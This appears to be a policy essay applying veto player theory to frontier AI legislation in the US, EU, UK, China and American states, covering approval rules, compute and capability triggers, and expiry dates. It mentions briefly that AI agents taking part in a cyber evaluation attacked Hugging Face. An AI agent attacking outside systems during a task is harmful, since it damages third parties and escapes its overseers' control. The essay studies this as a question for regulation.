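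The criticism is more persuasive about large competitors than about start-ups. Anthropic's June proposal covered only developers who train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. It would exempt small companies, but a competitor just above those limits could face heavy costs. Amodei's motives are also hard to infer from his support, because a company that fears an accident and one that wants to burden its rivals would both ask for a law that binds everyone. Sacks pointed to another motive, that developers could face huge liability claims if their products enabled a serious cyberattack.

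Endorsing a slowdown may also have carried little risk, since an executive who expects the president to refuse one loses nothing by supporting it. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, though Altman did promise that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A binding bill that burdened each company would better test what the executives want.

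If the developers meant what they said, the president's refusal hurt them and mainly helped others. Chip makers and data centre builders gain from continued scaling whichever developer is ahead. The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026) reports that share prices slipped on the Monday after Amodei's essay because investors feared lower demand for chips and construction materials. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, dismissed the warnings as overblown. Developers who want to catch up with the leaders also benefit from the lack of a common limit.

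Anthropic still faced government restrictions under the status quo. According to The Korea Times, the Pentagon had tried to label its models a security risk, and one of its more advanced models had been under a temporary ban. The president can thus block a law that would bind every developer while his administration uses existing powers against one of them. A company on bad terms with the administration has more reason to want general rules than one the administration favours.

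By the end of November, Amodei was again asking for legislation, now including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, the first step of the September plan. It could do this on its own authority, without a vote, but it could not impose a limit on everyone.

### Whether stability is worth having

Tsebelis takes a "more agnostic position" on policy stability. Some of the scholars he discusses want governments that can respond quickly, while others want governments that cannot interfere with markets. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman recommends something in between, a parliamentary system with a senate that can block some decisions but not all. Tsebelis doubts that a consensus on the right speed is possible.

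Besides whether people like the status quo, he considers how an outside shock affects it. The ability to act quickly helps when a shock disturbs a desirable process, as in his example of the oil shock that interrupted economic growth in the 1970s. A government that cannot interfere may be better when the shock is beneficial, such as a rise in oil prices for an oil exporter.

The exception for harmful shocks means that someone can like the existing path of AI and still want a government that can change course. Amodei values AI progress but treats its sudden acceleration and the Hugging Face attack as reasons to act. In his view, veto players who preserve the present rules are failing to protect a process that was going well. The president, by contrast, said that AI and data centres could become a bigger source of economic development than oil, and warned against killing "the Golden Goose".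 If he is right that the acceleration is a windfall, veto players who prevent interference help the country.

Someone who fears a harmful shock still has to consider who would use the power to act quickly. With fewer veto players, a government could impose limits within weeks of an accident, and a later government could remove them just as fast. Developers have reason to dislike that instability, given Henisz's finding about investment, and so do people who rely on the limits for their safety.

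## Whether veto players explain the AI laws passed so far

If fewer veto players make it easier both to impose limits and to remove them, governments with few veto players should be able to change their AI laws more easily than governments with many. The statistical evidence for this comes from older subjects, mainly labour law and taxation. It shows how much the theory has explained there and which mistakes a study of AI law could repeat.

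### Labour laws in Western Europe

In *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies*, Tsebelis (1999) counted significant laws and decrees on working time and working conditions in 15 West European countries between 1981 and 1991. He measured the ideological distance between each government's two most distant veto players, relying mainly on experts' placement of parties on a left–right scale. As he expected, governments whose veto players were further apart passed fewer significant laws. Governments passed more of them the longer they stayed in office and the more they differed ideologically from their predecessors.

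The effect was small. According to Ganghof, the most divided government passed about one labour law fewer than a single-party government. The relationship is also no longer statistically significant without four governments, in Belgium, Sweden, Greece and the United Kingdom. Three of them held office for a very long time, which gave them longer to pass laws.

Ganghof also doubts that the study could have counted against the theory. A party's place on a left–right scale is a poor guide to what it wants from a law on night work, and the experts gave each party a single position for the whole period. If the expected relationship had not appeared, researchers would probably have blamed the scale and kept the theory. He concludes that the study could neither refute the theory nor support it. That seems slightly too strict, because random errors in measuring preferences usually hide a relationship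 rather than create one. But the result is still weak evidence, because four governments account for most of it.

### Tax cuts after the American reform of 1986

The American tax reform of 1986 offered a better opportunity to test the theory, because it put the same outside pressure on many governments at once. In *Why Did All but Two OECD Countries Initiate Tax Reform*, Hallerberg and Basinger (1996) argued that capital had become mobile enough to force other rich countries to respond. A government that wanted large cuts but needed other players' approval had to accept smaller ones. In the published study, they compared changes in marginal tax rates between 1986 and 1990 and found larger reforms in countries with one veto player than in countries with several.

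This comparison works only if governments wanted reform about equally but differed in their ability to pass it. Ganghof explains the cuts by arguing that finance ministers had come to expect different results from the same tax rates, which casts doubt on this assumption. If the shock changed ministers' minds in many countries, it may also have persuaded the other veto players in each country. They would then have agreed on tax cuts, and their number would not have mattered.

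Tsebelis cited Australia's Labor government as a single party that could cut taxes freely. However, the government did not control the Senate, which can reject tax bills but not amend them. Australia therefore made large tax cuts despite having an additional veto player.

A later study by Hallerberg and Basinger covers taxes on capital from 1980 to 1997 and again finds that veto players matter. Reform was more likely when there were fewer veto players and less ideological opposition to helping capital. Politics in competing countries also affected reform, because a government has less reason to cut taxes if vetoes prevent its competitors from cutting theirs. The dispute over the years after 1986 remains open, but both sides agree that governments react to each other.

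Actors can also want the same outcome and still disagree about policy. In Germany, according to Ganghof, both the parties and the Constitutional Court accept the principle of taxing different kinds of income equally. But the parties also have to think about elections and the budget, so they almost always favour exceptions. The judges, who don't have these concerns, became important veto players over taxation. Tsebelis expects the parties to absorb such judges because the parties choose them for their known positions, but the parties may know only the judges' general principles.

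The same could easily happen with AI. Two legislators may both want to prevent a catastrophe, but one expects a licensing law to do so and the other expects it to let a less careful country take the lead. A survey of their aims alone would place them at the same point.

### A larger test with 5,600 reforms

Follow-up studies have given mixed results. *Constraining Ministerial Power* (Becher 2009) examined labour market reforms between 1973 and 2000 and found that veto players limit how far ministers can pursue their party's aims. But a study of whether 17 democracies ratified 52 international labour conventions found no support for the theory.

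The broadest test is *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe* (Angelova, Bäck and colleagues, 2017). It uses more than 1,000 country reports to identify about 5,600 reforms of social, labour, economic and tax policy in 13 countries over 20 years, compared with 75 laws in Tsebelis's study. It also takes party positions from election manifestos, so a party's position can change over time.

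With all types of government combined, the distance between the coalition parties had no clear effect on the number of reforms. But in minimal winning cabinets, coalitions in which every party is needed for a majority, the predicted number of reforms fell from about 21 a year to 14 as the distance rose from its lowest to its highest value. There was no such effect in minority governments, which need opposition votes, or in oversized coalitions, which could lose a party and still have a majority.

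This pattern makes sense if veto players matter as the theory says but the theory misidentifies them. A party the government can do without may have no real veto, while an opposition party whose votes it needs may have one. However, Angelova and colleagues counted reforms without measuring how far each one moved policy. They also found that governments passed 21 to 26 percent more reforms in years when the economy shrank, depending on the statistical model. A country with divided veto players may therefore pass many laws in a crisis, and one with united veto players may pass few in quiet times.

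### Veto players and AI law in four jurisdictions

None of these studies is about AI. The table lists the veto players over new legislation in four jurisdictions, then compares them with the law in late 2026.

| Jurisdiction | Veto players | How easily they could change the law, judging by number alone | Law on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | The governing party, through its majority in the House of Commons | Easily | No bill as of September 2026 |
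| China | The leadership of the Communist Party | Easily | Frequent administrative rules on AI services |
| European Union | Commission, Council (by qualified majority) and Parliament | With difficulty | AI Act, passed in 2024 |
| United States | House, Senate (usually with 60 votes) and president | With difficulty | No comprehensive federal statute |

One of the two jurisdictions with few veto players has binding rules on AI, and so does one of the two with many. The number of veto players alone therefore doesn't explain which of the four have binding rules.

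In the United Kingdom, the House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year but can't stop them, and courts can't strike down an Act of Parliament. Labour won a large majority in July 2024 after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Yet the UK Government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator, but the committee can only make recommendations.

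Britain's lack of a new AI law is compatible with the theory, because having few veto players permits change without causing it. A new law would have been just as compatible, so the case gives the theory little support. The explanation has to come from what the government wanted. Ministers may have come to expect that a law would drive AI companies away, or put other bills first.

Dividing the government into rival ministries, each with a veto, could explain the missing bill, but a researcher would need evidence, beyond the absence of a bill, that a particular minister could have stopped one. Ganghof criticises a similar step in a study of pension reform. When a powerful British government made concessions that the theory did not predict, the study split the executive into several players, which made the theory fit again.

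China's leadership faces no independent legislature or court that could block it. In July 2023 its internet regulator and six other agencies issued rules on generative AI, three months after publishing a draft, and the rules took effect in August. The South China Morning Post reported in July 2026 that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable their customised humanlike agents ahead of newer rules on AI services that imitate human interaction. Tsebelis counted government decrees as well as laws in his labour study, so these rules should count as policy change too. One would expect frequent change from a single veto player.

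The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because outsiders can't observe the bargaining. Each of the seven agencies may have been able to hold up the 2023 rules, or the leadership may have decided everything. The final text was more lenient than the draft in several respects, which could mean that the agencies compromised or that they learned from companies' comments.

The European Union's AI Act can fit the theory even though many veto players had to agree to it. Before the Act, no EU law dealt specifically with AI, but every member state could pass its own. A government that wanted light regulation might still prefer one moderate European law to 27 national ones. If all the veto players disliked that default, they could agree to replace it.

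The Council's voting rule also helped the AI Act pass. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models and proposed codes of conduct instead. The three countries have almost half the EU's population, but blocking a law in the Council takes at least four governments. A month later, the negotiators agreed on binding rules and reserved the strictest ones for the most powerful models. A researcher who counted every government as a veto player would have wrongly predicted that the negotiations would fail.

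*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (Sharma 2024) shows that the Act's rules on software that is supposed to recognise people's emotions were a compromise. The Commission's first draft mainly required companies to tell people when they used it. Civil society groups wanted a ban because they considered the science behind it false. The final Act bans it in workplaces and schools but allows it for investigating crimes. Reluctant veto players may have prevented a wider ban, but the Commission did not get its own draft passed unchanged either, so it was not an agenda setter that could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

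In the United States, the theory predicts that federal laws will be hard to pass, and Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law. Sharma found in 2024 that members had introduced AI bills, many with support from both parties, but that none had got far. At first sight this case fits the theory best, but it would be stronger evidence if a veto had stopped a frontier law that majorities in both chambers wanted. Without such an episode, Congress may simply lack a majority for any particular law, just as the British government has not introduced one. Congress can also act when its members agree. In 2025 it passed the Take It Down Act, which makes online platforms remove sexual images published without consent, including images made with AI.

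Comparing executive orders with statutes within the United States is more informative, because the country and the technology stay the same. President Biden issued an order on AI in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it 15 months later, in January 2025. Congress passed no statute on frontier AI in that time. The theory predicts this difference, since a president can issue or revoke an order alone, while a statute needs the agreement of several players. The comparison is still imperfect, because an executive order mostly instructs government agencies, so a president has less to lose by issuing one than Congress has by passing a law that binds companies.

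### Why four cases can't settle the question

There are at least three competing explanations: the number of veto players, what they want, and whether leading developers are based in the jurisdiction. Even if each factor were a yes or no, there would be eight possible combinations, and four jurisdictions can cover at most half of them.

The third explanation fits the United States and the EU better than China and the United Kingdom. A government may hesitate to burden companies that bring it tax revenue and military advantages, while a government without such companies has less to lose. The United States has the most leading developers and no comprehensive law, and the EU has few of them and the broadest law. But China also has major developers and regulates them often, and the United Kingdom has fewer than the United States and no bill. One could account for China by adding that its leaders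 have other reasons to control what AI systems tell people, but with so few cases, one can always add another reason to make an explanation fit.

These jurisdictions also influence each other, as countries did in Hallerberg and Basinger's study of capital taxes. British ministers may be waiting to see what Washington does. An American company that already tests its models for the EU may object less to a similar law at home, which would make it easier to end deadlock in Congress. The EU's law could therefore affect whether Congress passes one, even though no European actor has a veto in the US.

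### How to design a better test

Tsebelis, König and Debus (2010), in *Veto Players, Reform Processes and Policy Change*, consider how institutional power, preferences and the location of the status quo interact. A better test for AI would measure all three before the votes.

American states would make a good sample. Their legislatures consider similar AI bills under the same federal law, and people in every state can use much the same models. Elections change the veto players while most other things stay the same, as when Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November 2026. Most states have no leading developer, so researchers could also check whether the states with one behave differently. The states copy each other's laws, so they would provide less evidence than fifty independent cases.

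To measure preferences, researchers could interview the leaders of each party and chamber before a session, along with the governor. They would ask which provisions each person would accept, what results each wants, and what each expects to happen without a law. The answers to the first two questions would separate policy preferences from outcome preferences. The third would show whether a disagreement is about values or forecasts. (Politicians may hide their real limits in such interviews, so researchers should compare the answers with earlier votes.)

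The default is harder to code. Angelova and colleagues considered it practically impossible to place a whole body of existing law on the same scale as a government, so they used the average position of the governments of the previous four years. That would work badly for frontier AI, because most earlier governments passed no law on it and their average position would stay the same however much the models improved. Researchers would do better to code two defaults for every vote.

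| | Legal baseline | Scaling trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| What to record | Duties in force on the day of the vote and duties already scheduled | A forecast of compute, capability and deployment if the bill fails |
| Source | Statutes, regulations and court rulings | Forecasts that experts and legislators made before the vote |
| When the default changes | A law passes, a court rules, or a duty starts or expires | People revise the forecast |
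| Effect of a higher capability forecast under unchanged law | None | Some players may now accept a limit that they rejected before |

The last row describes an observation that would distinguish the two readings. Suppose a governor is content with AI systems that can work unsupervised for up to a day. In March she expects them to reach eight hours by the end of the year, so she vetoes a bill that would limit them to a day. In June an unexpectedly capable model leads forecasters to predict a week, and the legislature passes the same bill again. If she now signs it, a change in the legal baseline cannot explain her decision, because the law and her own limit are the same as in March. If forecasts change many times and votes never change in response, while deals cluster around the dates on which duties start or expire, the legal reading predicts votes better.

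She might also sign because news about the model made the bill popular. Researchers could check this by comparing the bill with one that has little to do with the forecast, such as a ban on faked images in election advertisements. If support for both bills rises equally, publicity is the more likely cause. Researchers could also look at cases where forecasts fall, for instance after a developer pauses training. If the scaling reading is right, some players should then become less willing to accept a limit.

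Researchers also need to record both changes in the law and changes in outcomes. In a study of Danish taxation, *The Political Economy of High Income Taxation*, Ganghof (2007) distinguishes the legal status quo from the substantive one. Denmark cut its corporate tax rate from 50 to 28 percent between 1989 and 2005, yet its income tax revenue was about a quarter higher as a share of national income in 2002 than in 1975. Earlier laws had taxed capital so lightly that reformers could cut some rates and still raise more money. Ganghof argues that Denmark had to change its tax laws drastically to preserve the overall tax burden. Where preserving an outcome requires changing the law, veto players who block legal change may cause the outcome to change more.

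An AI law's effects could change even if its text stays the same. Suppose a compute threshold covers five developers when it takes effect but, if left unchanged, would cover twenty after two years. A united legislature might raise the threshold so that it still covers five, while a divided one might leave it alone. Researchers would then find more change under the united legislature if they compared legal texts, but more under the divided one if they compared coverage. If this pattern holds generally across states, divided veto players preserve a law's text but not its effects.

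Researchers should publish their list of veto players and their predictions before they see the votes. Ganghof notes that existing indices include anywhere from two to ten types of veto player and rank countries quite differently, so at least one index is likely to correlate with almost any result. A prediction made in advance could fail, and it would count against the theory if states with widely separated veto players passed frontier AI laws as often as states with united ones, even though leaders in both groups disliked the default equally.

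## Rules that change what happens when no one agrees

Legislators can change the default that researchers have to take as given. Congress did this with American drug law in 1962. Under a 1938 statute, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying, unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stepped in. Since 1962, the company has had to wait until the FDA approves the drug. The same agency still decides, so Congress didn't add a veto player. But when the agency's officials can't decide, a new drug now stays off the market, whereas under the old law it went on sale.

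Legislators could require approval for frontier AI in the same way. They could also tie duties to something measurable, let an agency update a number, or set an end date for a rule.

### Approval before release

Thalidomide, a sedative, nearly reached American pharmacies under the 1938 drug law, which let a company sell a new drug after 60 days unless the FDA acted. The company applied in September 1960. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, doubted the evidence that the drug was safe and repeatedly declared the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. The company gave up in March 1962, after doctors in Germany and Australia had linked the drug to severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide but very few in the United States, where it had reached patients only as samples. Keeping it off the American market had depended on Kelsey's persistence.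 Under the 1962 rule, which required FDA approval before sale, the drug would have stayed off the market even if no one had reviewed the application.

The same reviewer would also keep good drugs from patients who need them. After 1962, the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year fell by more than half, although it fell in other countries too. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees, hire more reviewers and set target dates for decisions. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008) that the quicker decisions saved patients between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons took away at most about 56,000. Much of the delay therefore came from a shortage of staff, and Congress could reduce it without giving up the approval rule. A drug still isn't approved automatically when the FDA misses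 a target date. Deadlines may make approvals less safe, though. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that drugs approved just before a target date had more safety problems, but the agency disputed some of their data.

Nuclear licensing shows how an approval rule can give something close to a veto to people who have no vote on the licence. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, federal regulators began to require evacuation plans. A utility on Long Island finished the Shoreham nuclear plant in 1984, at a cost that reached about $6 billion, but the county and the state refused to take part in an evacuation plan for it. By the time the Nuclear Regulatory Commission cleared the plant for full power in 1989, the utility had agreed to close it.

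Delay is harder to weigh against safety for reactors than for drugs. The commission approved no construction of new reactors between 1978 and 2012, but slow growth in electricity demand and rising building costs had already led utilities to cancel orders. Some of the delay probably caused deaths, because coal plants pollute the air. *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (Kharecha and Hansen, 2013) estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths worldwide by replacing fossil fuels. No accident at an American commercial reactor has caused a confirmed radiation death among the public, but nobody knows how many accidents the licensing rules prevented.

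In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reports that the bill would keep an advanced model off the market until the model met safety criteria. Senator Hawley's press release, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), mentions only a duty to submit information to the Department of Energy before deployment. An overworked department that did nothing would block a release only if Nextgov's description is right. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, still listed the bill as a proposal in February 2026.

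Requiring prior approval addresses the reading of the status quo as continued scaling, because developers could no longer scale by default. But approval before release covers only deployment. METR reported in August 2026 that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a cyber evaluation, so a rule about releases would not have stopped them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes acting earlier. Governments would let a company accumulate the most advanced chips only if it accepted oversight, and only such companies could train above a compute threshold. The threshold would rise over time so that it kept covering only a few systems.

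Approval would probably also be slow compared with AI progress. The FDA aims to review a standard drug in ten months. By the UK AI Security Institute's estimate, the length of task that AI models can complete grows about fivefold in that time, so a model whose review took as long could be out of date before anyone was allowed to use it. The delay would be harmful if the model could have helped companies find and fix flaws in their software.

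The president would be the most obvious obstacle to such a law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the think tank CSIS, describes how his administration briefly explored requiring a government review before release. It did so after Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026 because the model could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. However, compliance with the order the White House issued in June was voluntary. Developers with a new model to sell would also oppose an approval law.

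### Duties that start automatically

A trigger is a rule that imposes a duty once a specified event occurs, without another vote. If legislators can't agree at that point, the duty still takes effect, because stopping it would require a new law. Triggers connect the two readings of the status quo by making developers' legal duties depend on how far scaling has gone. How well this works depends on what the law measures and who measures it.

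Most triggers for frontier AI rules use training compute. California's SB 53 does, and Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would too. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at the governor's request, warns that such thresholds focus on what people can measure, even where they can't fully measure the risk.

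Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of o1, a model OpenAI released in September 2024. It gave better answers when it used more computation on each question. Computation that a model uses after training is called inference. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet it almost certainly fell below the usual threshold of 10^26 FLOP. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing compute thresholds and finds that none attaches a duty to inference. It also lists other ways to build a capable model below a threshold, such as fine-tuning a smaller model or reusing parts of existing ones.

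A trigger could refer to dangerous capabilities directly. Developers already make promises with such triggers, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls if-then commitments. For example, a developer might promise to tighten security and monitor how people use a model if it finds that the model can meaningfully help novices create and use biological weapons. SB 53 gives the largest developers' promises some legal force, but each developer still chooses the capability threshold, runs the tests and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold.

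Even small choices about testing can affect whether a model falls below the threshold. If a model's true ability lies exactly at the threshold, any one honest test has a 50 percent chance of putting it below. If the developer can run four independent versions of the test and rely on whichever it prefers, the chance that at least one puts the model below rises to 94 percent. California forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. A developer that chose the most favourable of four plausible tests might well qualify for that exemption.

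Outside evaluators would have less reason to choose in this way. According to CSIS, legislators amended SB 53 in July 2025 to require hiring them, but removed the requirement before the final vote. A similar requirement was dropped from New York's RAISE Act after fierce opposition, but Illinois made audits compulsory. In its analysis *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists two industry associations, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, among the bill's opponents, while Anthropic supported it. None of these three was a veto player, but the committee says legislators dropped the audits and made other cuts to address the opposition's concerns.

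Governments can also test models themselves. The American order of June 2026 sets up classified tests to identify the models it covers, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). Secrecy makes it harder for a developer to train a model to pass, but also prevents outsiders from checking the result. In the EU, the Commission can evaluate a model without relying on the developer's tests. But its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when these powers were about to take effect, as Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

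Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather base the trigger on the company, for instance on its yearly spending on AI research. Accountants already check such figures, and a company can't avoid the rule by making one model smaller. But this trigger would also cover a large developer's harmless models and miss a small company that built something dangerous cheaply. Legislators can avoid measurement by using a date as the trigger. When the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, it set fixed dates rather than tying the start to the publication of technical standards, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out. Nobody can dispute whether a date has arrived, but it may arrive before anyone is ready.

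### Letting an agency update the number

A compute threshold can become outdated as technology changes, and a legislature can let an agency update it. Article 51 of the EU AI Act obliges the European Commission to amend the threshold of 10^25 FLOP "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. Article 97 gives the Parliament and the Council three months to object, and either can extend that period by three months. The table compares this procedure with an ordinary amendment, using voting figures from the EU's treaties.

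| | Ordinary amendment | Update by the Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to agree | The Parliament and a qualified majority in the Council, on a proposal from the Commission | The Commission |
| Who can stop it | A majority in the Parliament, or four governments with more than 35 percent of the population | A majority of all members of the Parliament, or 20 governments with at least 65 percent of the population |
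| Result if the Parliament and Council do nothing | The old number stays | The new number takes effect |

The Parliament and the Council take part in both procedures, but deadlock between governments now helps the side that wants to change the threshold. According to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. If the Commission lowered it instead, they would need 18 other governments to join them in blocking the change.

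They couldn't make the Commission act, however. An internal note put a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April it still hadn't committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months, as Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. The official text of late July still gave 10^25. Delegation thus removes some veto players from the decision but leaves one actor whose inaction preserves the old number. (The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, which partly makes up for an outdated number.)

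Earlier drafts of California's SB 53 let the attorney general change the definition of the developers it covers. According to the Assembly committee, legislators removed this power, again to address opposition. The final law only requires the Department of Technology to advise the legislature each year, starting by 1 January 2027, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains in *California's SB 53*. If legislators disagree about the advice, the threshold stays at 10^26. Anyone who expects to gain from drift therefore has reason to prefer annual advice to a regulator who can change the definition.

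The law also affects what the department is likely to recommend. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department must consider whether developers can tell before training that a rule will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute meets the first criterion better than capability does, because a developer can plan how much compute to use but can't test a model's abilities until the model exists.

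A definition can also update automatically, as an indexed minimum wage does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. No agency has to change a number, though someone has to keep the tests current. But a model that could help someone make a weapon would drop out of coverage once the best models were more than a year ahead of it, even though it was no less dangerous.

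Delegated updating mainly addresses the legal reading of the status quo. It keeps existing duties applied to the intended models as capability grows, but it doesn't slow that growth. It also can't fix a poor measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that even frequent updates by experts won't make training compute a good guide to danger if capability comes increasingly from inference.

### Expiry dates

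The Commission's power to update the threshold runs for five years from August 2024, then renews automatically for another five unless the Parliament or the Council objects. By contrast, most rules with expiry dates end unless legislators agree to keep them. Who benefits when a rule ends this way depends on whether it restricts something or permits it.

In 1994, Congress banned the sale of many semi-automatic weapons for ten years. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add a renewal to another gun bill, but that bill failed, and the ban expired in September. The expiry date favoured people who wanted to sell or own the weapons, because they only had to prevent an agreement.

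The Export-Import Bank, a federal agency that helps foreign customers buy American goods, was authorised to make new loans only until the end of June 2015. Opponents in the House kept a renewal from reaching a vote, and the bank made no new loans for five months. When the House finally voted in October, it supported renewal by 313 to 118. The expiry date had favoured the side that wanted less lending, even though that side was a minority.

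Both kinds of law could apply to AI. Suppose a legislature chooses between the following two laws, each of which lasts three years.

| Law | What developers may do for three years | What they may do if no renewal passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on training runs above 10^27 FLOP | Train smaller models only | Train models of any size |
| Permission for runs above 10^27 FLOP, which the law otherwise forbids | Train models of any size | Train smaller models only |

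The expiring ban addresses the legal reading of the status quo by forcing legislators to reconsider a restriction, but scaling resumes if they can't agree. The expiring permission addresses the scaling reading, because developers could continue scaling only if all the veto players agreed again. Supporters of strict rules would oppose an expiry date on a ban if they had the votes for a permanent one. Developers and their investors would oppose an expiry date on a permission, since a data centre takes more than three years to pay for itself.

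Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would ban building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed laws that met a list of conditions and expressly ended the moratorium. If Congress could not agree on those laws, the ban would continue. The laws would have to ensure, among other things, that the government approves AI products before their release and that workers share in the gains. A later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting the conditions, but opponents of AI regulation, rather than its supporters, would then need a new law. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June 2026, according to her office. WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber.

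### Getting consent for a new default

The fate of Sanders's bill shows the main objection to all four devices. A new default is a change in the law, so the veto players who block a limit on AI can also block a rule that would lead to one. In the earlier example, the law stands at 1 and the veto players at 2, 4 and 7. Suppose a bill would move the law to 6 in three years unless the players agreed on something else. Once the law was at 6, the player at 7 would veto any loosening. The player at 2 can foresee this and would veto the bill now. The same player would accept a default of up to 3, which is also the strictest law that could pass directly. Changing the default is therefore as hard as changing the policy if everyone can predict what the default will lead to.

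Often, though, people can't predict whom a rule will hurt. For about a decade before 1988, Congress closed no major military base, because members protected the bases in their own districts. That year it agreed to let an independent commission draw up a list of closures, which would take effect as a whole unless Congress passed a resolution against it. Members voted for this rule before they knew which bases the commission would choose. Congress later approved four more rounds, the last in 2005, and never blocked a list. It has since refused the Pentagon's requests for another round.

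The same reasoning could help with a capability trigger. Suppose four veto players each represent a region with one leading developer. A proposed law would stop the first developer whose model crosses a dangerous threshold. That developer's region would lose 20, but every region would gain 8 from the lower risk. If each developer is equally likely to be first, each region expects to gain 8 and lose 5, so all four players accept. Once everyone knows which developer will be first, its region expects a net loss of 12, and its representative vetoes the law. Agreement is therefore easier before then. An approval rule for models that are almost ready for sale has less of this advantage, because companies already know whether it would delay them.

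A temporary rule may also win over a player who is unsure of its effects. Take a legislator who thinks an approval rule has a 40 percent chance of making her better off by 1 unit a year and a 60 percent chance of making her worse off by the same amount. Over ten years, she expects to lose 2 units from a permanent rule, so she rejects it. With a two-year trial that showed whether the rule benefits her, she would expect to lose 0.4 units during the trial but have a 40 percent chance of gaining another 8 by keeping the rule for the remaining years. Her expected gain from the trial is therefore 2.8 units, if the other players would also agree to renew a rule that worked.

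A trial period doesn't help with a player who is certain to dislike the rule, because even a temporary rule would leave that player worse off. Legislators might also learn little from a trial if no dangerous model appeared during it. The restriction would then lapse, and its supporters would have to win every veto player's consent again.
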